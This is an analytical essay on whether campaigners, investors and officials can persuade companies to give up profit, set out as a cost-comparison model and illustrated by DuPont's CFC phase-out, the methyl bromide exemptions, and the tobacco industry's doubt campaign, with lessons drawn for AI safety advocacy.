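# Can companies be persuaded to act against their financial interests? Historical cases and their lessons for AI advocacy

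## What counts as acting against financial interest, and how pressure works

Many companies make money from practices that other people want them to stop. Campaigners, employees, investors and officials have pressed firms to drop chemicals, suppliers, products and military contracts, sometimes by seeking a new law and sometimes by going straight to the company. David Baron, a political economist at Stanford, called the direct route "private politics". In *Private Politics* (2003), he explained that it is private because the parties don't rely on lawmaking or the courts, and politics because they try to impose their will on others.

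Greenpeace took that route in the summer of 2000. It wanted Coca-Cola, a sponsor of the Sydney Olympics, to stop using hydrofluorocarbons, a family of greenhouse gases, as the refrigerant in its drinks machines. Instead of lobbying the Australian government, it published a poster of Coke's polar bears sitting worriedly on a melting ice cap and asked people to paste it on the machines (Baron 2003, *Going Head to Head*). Coca-Cola announced that it would stop using the gases by the 2004 Athens games.

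A concession is a change of practice that a company makes after someone presses for it. Concessions are common, but it is harder to say whether any of them went against the company's financial interests. The answer matters to people who want frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) to forgo revenue for safety.

### Profit sacrifice and its lookalikes

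A company makes a profit sacrifice when it chooses a course that leaves it with less money over the long run than an available alternative would. Most apparent sacrifices don't meet this definition, because either the company ends up no worse off in the long run or the more profitable alternative wasn't actually available.

Take the long run first. In 1997 the oil company BP broke with its industry on climate change and set a goal of cutting its own carbon dioxide emissions by 10 percent. That looks costly. But an assistant to BP's chief executive gave a commercial reason: petrol costs about the same everywhere, so drivers choose partly by what they think of the company, and a firm with a poor record might lose them. If he was right, BP was accepting lower profit now for more later, which is an investment. (If he was wrong it was a bad investment, and that isn't a sacrifice either. The test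 is what the firm could reasonably expect when it chose.)

It is harder to judge whether a more profitable option was available. In 1995 Shell UK planned to sink the Brent Spar, a 14,500-ton oil storage platform, in the North Sea. Greenpeace activists occupied it in front of television cameras, and by June a boycott had cut sales at German Shell stations by 20 to 30 percent. Shell UK gave up the plan and said it would try to dismantle the platform on land. Shell was surely worse off than if Greenpeace had never campaigned, but by then it could only drop the plan or keep it and go on losing customers, and dropping it may well have cost less. A company that changes course to avoid a cost imposed by campaigners is still acting in its financial interest.

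Laws change a company's options more obviously. A manufacturer that stops selling a product because parliament has banned it is obeying the law, so we can't infer whether it could have been persuaded. The distinction is less clear when a firm acts before a law is passed. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2013) models a firm, activists and a regulator over time, and finds that when there is a regulator, the firm regulates itself to pre-empt public rules. No law yet requires such a firm to act, but it does so to avoid a worse outcome.

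Baron (2001), in *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy*, sorted the motives for this kind of conduct into profit maximisation, altruism and threats by activists. Only altruism produces a profit sacrifice in the sense used here, but any of the three can produce a concession that looks the same from outside.

*Corporate Social Responsibility Through an Economic Lens* (2008), by Forest Reinhardt, Robert Stavins and Richard Vietor, asks whether firms may, can, should and do sacrifice profits in the social interest. American law mostly lets them, because courts rarely second-guess a manager who can point to some plausible benefit to the company. Whether they can keep doing it depends on competition, since a firm that takes on costs its rivals avoid tends to lose sales or investors. Whether they should depends on whether the money buys more social good than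 it costs. The paper found little solid evidence that firms regularly sacrifice profits, because much of what looks like sacrifice is also consistent with ordinary profit-seeking.

### The firm's decision as an inequality

If altruism is rare, most concessions should follow from a comparison of costs. A firm that counts only money concedes when

*expected cost of refusing > net cost of conceding.*

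Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, built a formal model around this comparison. An activist makes a demand, promises a reward if the firm meets it (public praise, say, or a seal of approval) and threatens harm if the firm does not. Write π(x₀) for the firm's profit under current practices, π(x_D) for its profit after meeting the demand, r for the reward and h for the harm. The firm concedes only if

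π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x₀) − h.

Equivalently, the harm h must be at least as large as the lost profit π(x₀) − π(x_D) minus the reward r. Baron and Diermeier liken this to extortion, because the campaign leaves the firm worse off whichever option it picks. In their model, the activist also raises the demand until the firm is indifferent between giving in and holding out. A campaign that can do only modest damage therefore will not extract an expensive change from a firm that decides on profit alone.

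Suppose campaigners ask a manufacturer to replace a cheap ingredient. The substitute would add $3 million a year to its costs. It would also make the product slightly less attractive, and the firm would lose another $7 million a year in profit as some customers left for rivals that still use the old ingredient. Conceding would therefore cost $10 million a year. The campaigners threaten a boycott, which the firm thinks has a one in four chance of costing it $16 million a year, an expected loss of $4 million a year. The firm refuses because conceding would cost more than it expects to lose from the boycott.

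Now suppose the firm's rivals will make the same change if it does. It then won't lose customers to them, so conceding costs only the $3 million for the ingredient, while refusing still costs $4 million. The firm concedes, even though the boycott threatens no greater loss than before and its leaders haven't changed their views.

Conceding was not a profit sacrifice, because it left the firm 1 million dollars a year better off than refusing would have, although 3 million poorer than if the campaigners had left it alone. If the firm had conceded on its own, at a cost of 10 million a year when refusing cost 4 million, it would have sacrificed 6 million a year. Whether companies can be persuaded to act against their financial interests is therefore two questions. The first is whether pressure can make a firm give up profit that it would otherwise have kept, and the inequality explains how that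 happens. The second is whether a firm will ever concede when conceding costs more than refusing.

The proviso about the rivals matters because, if they would change regardless, the firm could stay out, keep its cheap ingredient and pick up their customers. It might then lose nothing by refusing. An agreement among competitors has to counter that temptation, either by starting only once everyone has signed or by punishing those who stay out.

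A firm can also only guess what refusing a demand will cost, and it can influence that cost by fighting the campaign. In an extension of Baron and Diermeier's model, the campaign's probability of success rises with public sympathy and falls with the effort the firm puts into resisting. In 1982 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson threatened the brewer Anheuser-Busch with a national boycott unless it directed 15 percent of its bank deposits, purchases and wholesaler positions to black-owned businesses or black wholesalers. The company thought its record was good, since minorities made up 18 percent of its employees and it kept 10 million dollars in minority-owned banks. It sent a black vice president to hold press conferences in the cities where Jackson was speaking. The campaign stalled, and in 1983 Jackson attributed his earlier criticism to "a failure of communication".

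### Four levers, and who can pull them

Anyone who wants a concession from a company can raise the cost of refusing, lower the cost of conceding, bind its rivals to the same terms, or change what its decision-makers value. Binding rivals is one way to lower the cost of conceding, but it is important enough to treat separately.

Most people picture pressure as customers making it expensive for a company to refuse. This works best where customers can see the brand and switch easily. According to research that Baron and Diermeier cite, the animal rights group PETA succeeded in its campaigns on animal testing against cosmetics firms but failed against pharmaceutical companies. A firm that sells nothing to the public can still be pressured through the companies that buy from it. The Rainforest Action Network, an American environmental group, wanted the timber company Boise Cascade to stop logging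 old-growth forest, and started with shops that served the public. Kinko's, a chain of copy shops, quickly pledged to stop buying old-growth products. Home Depot agreed to phase them out, and its competitor Lowe's gave in before the campaigners had run any advertisements. Facing the loss of part of its market, Boise Cascade then agreed to stop.

Other people can hurt a company too. In the Brent Spar affair, worker representatives on Shell Germany's supervisory board protested against the dumping, the mayor of Leipzig barred Shell petrol from city vehicles, and the German economics minister announced his ministry would join the boycott. Staff can leave or make it harder to hire. Investors can file shareholder resolutions or divest, which means selling a company's shares, or refusing to hold them or finance the company, because of its conduct. Courts can award damages, and governments can threaten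 new rules.

Lowering the cost of conceding gets less attention. Giving a company time helps, as when Coca-Cola had four years to change its machines. Expertise also helps. In 1990 Environmental Defense, which had criticised McDonald's waste plans, proposed talks with the company, and the two set up a joint task force. The task force found that 79 percent of the waste on restaurant premises arose behind the counter, and it identified 40 steps to cut solid waste by 80 percent. Praise and seals of approval ought to help too, but Baron and Diermeier think activists can seldom deliver rewards that firms notice, and they give this as one reason campaigns are mostly negative.

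Binding rivals to the same concession protects the firm that makes it first. When Citigroup gave in to the Rainforest Action Network over its financing of environmentally damaging projects, its chief executive, Charles Prince, offered to telephone the next two targets, Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, and urge them to do the same. According to Baron and Diermeier, he made the offer because Citigroup now had costs that its competitors lacked and wanted them to share the burden. Rivals can also be bound by a collective commitment, which most firms in an industry make jointly, or by law. Campaigners have reason to be wary of collective commitments, because an industry that sets its own rules also decides how strict they are. Over 90 percent of the members of the American forest products industry joined its own forestry standard, and Baron and Diermeier read such schemes partly as a way for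 firms to avoid competing to offer larger concessions.

The remaining lever, changing what decision-makers value, is the only one that can make a company truly sacrifice profit. If they care enough about an outcome, they may accept the 10 million dollar loss instead of the 4 million dollar one. Staff and friends may persuade them, or owners may appoint someone who already cares. The Rainforest Action Network chose Ford over General Motors as its climate target partly because it thought Ford's chairman, Bill Ford, was sympathetic. Decision-makers' values can also lead a company to resist a campaign. Baron and Diermeier allow for firms that refuse on principle to give in to coercion, even when giving in would cost less.

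### Why cases mislead

It would be natural to collect famous campaigns, count the successes and see which lever was at work. Several things get in the way.

Baron writes that "the boycotts we remember are generally the ones that worked", and he suspects that a complete list would show that most boycotts fail. Activists also favour targets that they expect to yield, so a high success rate among those targets may be a poor guide to how a stubborn company would respond to the same pressure.

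Counting recorded concessions can also understate the effect of pressure, because some firms change before anyone targets them. Baron compares this with the American president's veto, whose importance can't be judged from the few bills presidents veto because Congress writes bills with the veto in mind. Campaigns can also do harm that goes unseen. In Baron and Diermeier's model, a firm that would readily concede has a reason to look tough, for instance by fighting regulators or joining a lobby group, so that activists go elsewhere. I would not try to estimate the net effect from a handful of cases, and measuring it across many firms is difficult too.

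Motives are hard to identify because companies have reasons to misdescribe them. A manager who gives up profit out of conviction has reason to tell shareholders that the decision will pay off eventually, while one who gives in to a threat would rather cite values. Kinko's said that the campaigners' demands matched its own environmental policy, which may have been true. *The Economics and Politics of Corporate Social Performance*, a paper by Baron, Maretta Harjoto and Hoje Jo, lists five explanations for why firms behave well: consumers reward it, investors reward it, employees and other suppliers reward it, it deflects social pressure, or managers treat it as a perk and indulge their own tastes at the company's expense. Only the last involves a loss to the firm. Telling these explanations apart took a statistical model and, according to Stanford GSB's *Social Pressures Affect Corporate Strategy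 and Performance*, data on 2,010 companies. Historians still have to argue over the motives for single decisions, such as DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs.

We also can't know for certain what a company would have done without the campaign. Citigroup held out against the Rainforest Action Network for three years before it conceded. A *Wall Street Journal* columnist argued that the group succeeded with the big banks because the financial scandals of those years had left them without the credibility to resist. The campaign had begun two years before the scandals became public. Perhaps it would have failed without them, or perhaps it would only have taken longer. The timing of a decision, internal documents and the conduct of similar firms that faced no campaign can narrow the possibilities, but they can't settle the question.

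Five questions make the cases easier to compare. What did the campaigners demand? What would it have cost the firm to comply alone, and what if its rivals had to comply too? Who put pressure on the firm, and how? What did the firm change in practice, not just announce? Did the change last?

Whether a company keeps a promise often depends on the promise's form. A binding agreement, which an outside party can enforce in court or by arbitration, makes it expensive to back out. A unilateral commitment, which one firm makes without binding its rivals, leaves the firm free to weigh its financial interest again whenever the market changes. Ford, for example, pledged to raise the fuel economy of its sport utility vehicles by 25 percent by 2005, but announced that it would miss the goal after demand for large SUVs surged.

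## Why DuPont stopped making CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic chemicals that manufacturers used for decades to cool refrigerators and air conditioners, propel aerosol sprays, blow insulating foam and clean electronic circuit boards. They don't burn, are barely toxic and were cheap to make. DuPont, the American company that sold them as Freon, had more than half of the production capacity in the United States and nearly a quarter of the world's. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making them. Its chairman said the company had acted as soon as hard evidence of harm appeared, but critics said it wanted to sell a more expensive product instead.

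The stability that makes CFCs safe to handle also lets them damage the ozone layer, which absorbs much of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so over the years they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to split off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one of the three oxygen atoms in an ozone molecule, forming chlorine monoxide and leaving ordinary oxygen. A further reaction frees the chlorine, which can then break down more ozone, so a single chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

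### A promise, and customers who didn't wait

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California at Irvine, proposed this mechanism in *Nature* in 1974. The British scientist James Lovelock had already worked out that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere. Nobody had yet observed the ozone loss that the theory predicted.

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont joined other chemical companies in putting $3 to $5 million into academic research on the theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer, and urged Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the uncertainties to be resolved. Meanwhile, it pledged to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment", and repeated the promise in a *New York Times* advertisement on 30 June 1975. Greenpeace (1997),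 a critic of the company, reports that two weeks later a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman calling the theory "a science fiction tale". If the quotation is accurate, he didn't expect the company ever to have to keep its promise.

DuPont's customers acted sooner. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would phase out CFCs as aerosol propellants. Other consumer brands followed, putting as much as 25 percent of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Legislators in a dozen states introduced bills to regulate CFCs, and Oregon banned them in aerosols. According to a later White House summary, the federal government banned nonessential CFC aerosols in 1978, two years after the National Academy of Sciences upheld Molina and Rowland's conclusions.

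Johnson Wax sold to shoppers who could choose another product, and aerosol makers could use other propellants. DuPont sold an ingredient, so campaigners hurt it mainly through the companies it supplied, much as they later did with Boise Cascade. The change also happened too quickly for DuPont to bring a less harmful propellant to market.

The American ban on CFCs in spray cans left domestic producers with too many factories, and CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. Most European governments took weaker measures or none, so producers such as the British company ICI kept selling CFCs for spray cans. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont and its domestic competitors lost about 20 percent of the global market because of the American ban. DuPont therefore had good reason to fear any further rule that applied only in the United States.

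### From opposition to an international limit

In 1980, after a new National Academy report predicted an ozone loss of 16 percent, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the restrictions beyond aerosols and eventually banning CFCs. DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, to oppose the plan.

The threat soon faded. The Academy lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4 percent, and the Reagan administration had little sympathy for more regulation. DuPont then stopped funding research on substitutes, on which it had spent about $70 million in the late 1970s, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005). It had found several candidates, but some were too toxic and others too expensive. Richard Heckert, who later became chairman, wrote that they "could never hope to compete because they were more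 expensive".

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Models had predicted a slow thinning over many decades, and nobody had expected such a large or rapid loss. Scientists disagreed about whether industrial chlorine or a natural process was responsible, but the hole alarmed the public in a way that a gradual decline had not. CFC production had also returned to its mid-1970s level, because growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had made up for the loss of the spray-can market.

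In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled how further CFC growth would affect ozone and found significant loss in almost every scenario. They recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior management agreed. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, also believed that strict American regulation was coming unless the industry acted first.

DuPont announced its change of position that September, after the Alliance had announced its own. In a DuPont position statement, Joseph Glas, who ran the Freon division, still denied that current emissions posed any immediate hazard, but he called it prudent to limit emissions worldwide and backed a United Nations protocol to do so. He wrote that companies had lacked a market or regulatory incentive to commercialise substitutes, and that with the right incentives DuPont could introduce them in volume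 in roughly five years. This admission strengthened the case for a complete phase-out, which the company didn't yet support.

The Montreal Protocol, adopted in September 1987, required industrial countries to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. The EPA had pushed for a complete phase-out within ten years, while DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. DuPont accepted the treaty partly because it feared Congress would otherwise impose something harsher. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and American officials had assured DuPont that its terms would not favour European producers. DuPont would therefore no longer lose customers to rivals who kept producing as before, as it had after the aerosol ban.

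### Twenty days in March 1988

On 22 February 1988 three senators wrote to DuPont, challenging it to honour its promise from the 1970s, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. Heckert replied on 4 March in a letter that Greenpeace's case study *Du Pont* quotes at length. He stood by the commitment, but wrote that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions" and that no available measure showed how much CFCs had contributed to any observed change in ozone.

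The evidence against CFCs was stronger than that. Research aircraft had found chlorine monoxide over Antarctica the previous autumn, and Maxwell and Briscoe think this established the link between chlorine and the ozone hole. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had also fallen, by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. McFarland was the only panel member from industry. He and Steed recommended that DuPont curtail production, and management agreed.

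DuPont announced its new policy on 24 March, 20 days after Heckert's letter. *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the company now wanted "an orderly transition to the total phase-out" of the most damaging CFCs. DuPont gave no end date, but hoped to have alternatives for refrigeration within five years. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, said that "a late conversion is better than no conversion at all".

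A DuPont manager later told Congress that nobody had discussed the decision's financial effect that week. That may be true, since the company had considered the commercial side two years earlier. Its managers did discuss how the decision would look. The vice-president for external affairs warned that other producers would publicly withdraw first if DuPont hesitated, and he wanted DuPont to get most of the credit.

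### How a ban could pay

DuPont had less to lose from giving up CFCs than its market share suggests. CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, but that was only 2 percent of its revenue in 1987, and Falkner describes the margins as below average. Many companies could make the common types, and DuPont had to offer its largest customers steep discounts. *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts DuPont with fossil fuel companies, which would have little left if they gave up their main product.

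Expiring patents are a popular but poor explanation for DuPont's 1986 decision to turn against CFCs. The original patents had expired in the 1940s, and DuPont officials denied that patents had influenced the decision.

The substitutes offered DuPont a better business than CFCs. The main candidates were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone than CFCs, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. Both required difficult chemistry and factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so fewer companies could compete. DuPont had a strong research department and had already identified promising compounds. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the industry expected to sell the substitutes at 5 to 10 times the price of the two most common CFCs.

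No refrigerator maker would pay more for a substitute while CFCs remained on sale. Suppose a refrigerator costs 500 dollars and contains 2 dollars' worth of CFC. A substitute at ten times the price adds 18 dollars, or less than 4 percent. If every manufacturer has to pay this, few shoppers will put off buying a refrigerator. But a manufacturer that switches voluntarily spends 18 dollars more per refrigerator than its competitors, without making a better product. DuPont could therefore sell the substitutes profitably only if governments took CFCs off the market.

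Falkner doubts that this made the ban a good deal for the producers. They had fought regulation for over ten years, they had to pay for the conversion, and in his view they lost a profitable niche. Later events partly support him. CFC-113, a solvent that electronics firms used for cleaning, was the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Instead of waiting for DuPont's replacement, many of these firms switched to water-based cleaning or changed their process so that circuit boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Congress also taxed some of the windfall that producers would have earned as CFCs became scarce.

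DuPont didn't know in 1986 that this would happen. It expected total demand to shrink but higher prices to more than make up for the lost volume.

### Profit, science and the order of events

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont pursued its commercial interest, after the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation had changed that interest. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, puts more weight on what he calls an epistemic community, a network of atmospheric scientists and policymakers who agreed on the problem and pressed for a solution. Drawing on more than 35 interviews, he concluded that its members persuaded individuals, gained influence over official decisions and helped to change the policies of both the United States and DuPont. Falkner focuses mainly on the period after 1987 and reads the 1988 announcement as a strategic move by a company that anticipated the direction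 of regulation and wanted to help design it.

DuPont's opposition to regulation in 1980 is hard to explain on purely commercial grounds. CFC margins were already thin, DuPont had already identified substitutes, and the EPA was proposing the kind of ban that would have created a market for them, but DuPont organised a lobby against the ban. It had an obvious commercial reason to prefer a treaty to an American ban, but it did not campaign for a treaty until the ozone hole had appeared and its own scientists had done their modelling. The reversal of March 1988 is also hard to explain commercially, because the panel's report was new but the commercial prospects for substitutes had hardly changed since Heckert wrote his letter.

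Yet the scientific evidence doesn't fully explain DuPont's response. Falkner points out that the panel had not conclusively proved that CFCs caused the losses and had not prescribed any policy. Most of the industries that used CFCs had access to the same findings and kept defending the Montreal limits as a reasonable compromise, as DuPont could have done.

DuPont's later conduct is more revealing, because the company was keener on strict rules for CFCs, which it was leaving, than for HCFCs, the substitutes it was starting to sell. In 1991 its executives took new Arctic ozone measurements to the head of the EPA and encouraged him to phase out CFCs faster. Yet DuPont had argued against proposed bans on many HCFCs. It had a serious argument that customers without HCFCs might keep using CFCs for longer, but its representatives conceded that HCFCs also destroyed ozone (Multinational Monitor, 1990).

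The German producer Hoechst behaved similarly. It was moving out of cheap bulk chemicals, and CFCs made up only 0.5 percent of its turnover. In April 1989 it publicly promised to stop production by 1995, months before Greenpeace activists climbed the cranes at its Frankfurt plant. It stopped in 1994, before any other chemical company. Falkner grants that public concern in Germany mattered, but doubts that it would have been enough without the change in business strategy.

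These explanations are more compatible than they seem. The evidence and the prospect of regulation largely explain when DuPont acted, while its low profits from CFCs and its hopes for the substitutes explain why it could afford to.

### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a useful comparison because it also destroys ozone. Farmers pump it into the soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. In 1992, governments added it to the Montreal Protocol, the same treaty that covers CFCs. The science of ozone depletion was much firmer by then than in 1986, and cutting methyl bromide use promised a quick benefit to the ozone layer.

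Unlike DuPont, the producers of methyl bromide had no substitute to sell. They and many growers insisted that no adequate alternative existed, and they fought the treaty's expert committee when it disagreed. Industrial countries agreed to end methyl bromide use by 2005, but at the urging of the United States they allowed exemptions where doing without it would cause "a significant market disruption". Exemptions for CFCs had been limited to uses critical to health, safety or the functioning of society. The United States warned at a 2003 meeting that refusing its exemptions could break up domestic support for the treaty, and it obtained exemptions for almost 10,000 tonnes in 2005 alone. *Lessons from the Montreal Protocol delay in phasing out methyl bromide* (Gareau, 2015) traces the delay to actors who were able to put profit and politics ahead of precaution.

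The comparison is imperfect because strawberry growers had political allies and feared competition from abroad, and because scientists lowered their estimate of methyl bromide's potency in 1997. Producers with nothing else to sell also don't always win. In 1990 governments added the solvent methyl chloroform to the treaty despite lobbying from the chemical industry, though the electronics firms that bought such solvents were already finding ways to do without them, so the producers had fewer customers on their side. Even so, the methyl bromide case counts against the idea that good evidence alone would have persuaded DuPont to leave the CFC business if it had nothing to gain by leaving.

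### What DuPont gave up, and what its promise was worth

DuPont made a concession but probably didn't sacrifice profit. In 1986 it couldn't count on selling CFCs indefinitely under the old rules. If it kept fighting regulation, it risked another American ban that would send its customers to European rivals. An international limit protected it from that and gave it a good chance of leading a more profitable market. By March 1988 it could see that governments would probably tighten the treaty, so it gave up even less by announcing a phase-out. DuPont may well have earned less than it would have if nobody had discovered the problem, but it couldn't undo that discovery.

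Some DuPont managers may have been glad to stop making CFCs anyway. Glas told the *New York Times* about his children's delight at the news and said "it felt good" (Abbotts 1990, *Making of the Ozone Hole*). His conscience and the company's expected profits both favored stopping, so we can't tell from this case which would have prevailed if they had conflicted.

The 1975 pledge did not stop production when research showed a threat. It didn't say what evidence would count, who would judge it, or how soon production had to end, so DuPont decided all three itself. In 1986 its own scientists predicted that growing production would cause significant ozone loss, and the company responded by supporting a limit. In a letter of 4 March 1988, Heckert could repeat the promise while refusing drastic cuts. Even when DuPont accepted that the evidence called for a phase-out, it announced a goal and kept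 producing CFCs. *Du Pont's position on CFCs* (Glas, 1988) soon set the turn of the century as the target.

An immediate halt would also have caused problems, because millions of refrigerators and air conditioners needed CFCs for servicing. DuPont later planned to stop production at the end of 1994, but the American government asked it to continue for another year because car makers feared a shortage. DuPont's pledge had made no provision for customers who depended on CFCs, and AI companies that have made conditional promises to pause may face the same difficulty.

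The promise did let the senators quote DuPont's own words instead of arguing that it ought to care about ozone. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that their letter was widely seen as an embarrassment, but DuPont denied that it had affected the decision. When the company's representatives visited several senators to explain the new policy, they did not visit Robert Stafford, who had instigated the letter. DuPont had first responded to the letter with a refusal, and it changed course after the panel reported. The senators may have made it harder for DuPont to keep waiting, but the letter and the panel's report came too close together to separate their effects.

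The change lasted because governments turned it into law. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. Compliance still depended on enforcement. *The atmosphere is not following protocol*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that Chinese companies later told investigators openly that they were still using CFC-11 to make insulation and knew it was illegal.

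## Tobacco manufacturers that resisted and a pharmacy chain that stopped selling

DuPont could give up CFCs and keep 98 percent of its revenue, but a cigarette company that gave up cigarettes in the 1950s would have had almost nothing left. Almost any form of resistance was therefore cheaper than conceding, and the American manufacturers resisted for more than 40 years. Shops that sold cigarettes alongside thousands of other products would lose a much smaller share of their revenue by stopping, and in 2014 the pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling them.

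### The Frank Statement

In 1953 the presidents of five cigarette companies met to plan a response to research linking smoking with lung cancer. They hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton and agreed not to compete on health. No company would claim that a filter, or anything else, "makes a given brand less likely to cause you-know-what", according to a planning memorandum that the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit quoted in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009). The companies had made such claims until then. In 1943, for example, Philip Morris told smokers that they were "safer" with its brand. But claiming that one brand is safer reminds people that the others may be dangerous, so the companies had a shared interest in stopping.

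On 4 January 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. In the text reproduced in *TIRC Announced*, they said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and that they believed their products were not injurious to health. They accepted an interest in people's health as "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They promised to cooperate with public health officials and to pay for research "into all phases of tobacco use and health". A new Tobacco Industry Research Committee would spend the money, with a respected scientist in charge and an advisory board of scientists who had no stake in the industry.

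Some executives went further. George Weissman, a vice-president of Philip Morris, said in 1954 that the company "would stop business tomorrow" if it knew it was selling something harmful. Another vice-president repeated the promise in 1972. Like DuPont's pledge on CFCs, the promise left the company to judge the evidence, but Philip Morris had no other business to move into if the evidence showed that cigarettes were harmful.

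### What the companies knew

In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed 78 scientific papers and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. A British American Tobacco scientist who toured laboratories in the United States and Canada reported in 1958 that all but one of the people he met believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1962 another Reynolds chemist, Alan Rodgman, wrote that the company had left much of its data on smoke unpublished because the data concerned cancer-causing compounds or patentable material.

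The public learned most of this from lawsuits. In 1999 the federal government sued the manufacturers under a racketeering law written to fight organised crime. The trial lasted nine months and produced almost 14,000 exhibits. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers. They had falsely denied that smoking and secondhand smoke cause disease, that nicotine is addictive, that they adjusted nicotine levels to keep people addicted, and that they marketed to young people. They had also suppressed research to limit their liability.

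The findings on "light" cigarettes show how much the companies' advertising differed from what they knew privately. Smokers who switched to low-tar brands puffed more often, inhaled more deeply or covered the ventilation holes with their fingers, so they took in about as much tar as before. The companies understood this, for a time better than regulators did, but still marketed the brands to reassure smokers who were thinking of quitting. The appeals court upheld most of the judgment in 2009.

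Kessler found that the government had not proved that the companies deliberately held back feasible designs for less dangerous cigarettes. The defendants also argued, in Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), that the pledges in the Frank Statement were not false when they made them. This argument has some merit. The medical historian Allan Brandt, who testified for the government, conceded that "there was a group of skeptics" among scientists into the 1960s, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Trial Focuses on History of Smoking-Cancer Link*, and Kessler dated the scientific consensus to the Surgeon General's report of 1964. An executive could have signed the Frank Statement in honest doubt, but that doesn't excuse Philip Morris's chairman, who said in 1998 that he didn't know whether anyone died from smoking.

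### How doubt bought time

DuPont had also paid for research and asked for delay, but the tobacco companies made uncertainty a permanent strategy. *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (Brandt, 2012) argues that they created a scientific controversy by tying academics to the industry financially. The idea came from John Hill of Hill & Knowlton. In a passage quoted in PR Watch's *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science*, Brandt's book says that sponsoring research "implied that existing studies were inadequate or flawed" and made the industry look committed to finding the answer.

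The companies then had to keep the research they funded from finding evidence that smoking caused cancer. They chose the advisory board, and the first board included nobody known to favour the cancer hypothesis. Its chairman, Clarence Cook Little, testified in 1960 that the committee had sponsored no studies of tobacco smoke, which he thought a waste of time, and no epidemiology, the study of disease across populations. He also refused to fund animal experiments because he thought their results did not apply to people. The committee could still fund respectable science, but that science could leave the cancer question unresolved. When researchers surveyed its grant holders in 1989, only one in six said their work had anything to do with understanding smoking and health.

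The industry then spread the doubt to people who influenced others. According to histories quoted in *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, Hill & Knowlton helped a writer prepare an article called "Smoke Without Fear" and sent journalists more than 350,000 reprints, and Little's committee sent 176,800 doctors a booklet on the "cigarette controversy". Industry lawyers also directed some of the research money to "special projects" that would produce favourable results and witnesses for court cases.

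Doubt was useful to the companies because each audience could draw a different conclusion from it. A smoker could put off quitting, a legislator could wait for more evidence, and a juror could wonder whether cigarettes had caused this particular cancer. In 1972 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, described the strategy of the previous two decades as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He thought it had worked in court and in politics but was failing with the public. In court the companies could also argue that smokers had always known the risks, although this conflicted with their claim that nobody had proved any.

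Nobody can say how many years the companies' strategy delayed the response to smoking. In January 1954, 41 percent of Americans told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and by 1999 92 percent did. Addiction, tobacco-growing states and governments' own tobacco revenue would have slowed any response even if the industry had told the truth. But the companies believed the strategy was worth paying for, and they had better information about its effects than anyone else.

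*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) describes a 1989 planning document, written for a large British company, which shows that tobacco manufacturers knew their voluntary marketing codes were ineffective. They promoted the codes anyway, to head off binding rules and keep their access to governments.

### The states sue

People who sued the manufacturers over their smoking almost always lost, partly because jurors thought the smokers had chosen to smoke. In 1994 Mississippi sued to recover what the state had spent on treating poor patients with smoking-related diseases. The jurors' objection didn't apply to the state, which was suing over its own spending. Other states followed, and their lawyers obtained the industry's files.

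Liggett, the smallest of the big manufacturers, was the first to break with the others. It settled with several states in 1996, admitted in 1997 that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, and helped prosecutors against its rivals. Liggett was financially weak and sold mainly discount cigarettes, and losing a large case could have bankrupted it, so a settlement was worth more to it than to Philip Morris. Kessler later excluded Liggett from her injunction because it had withdrawn from the conspiracy.

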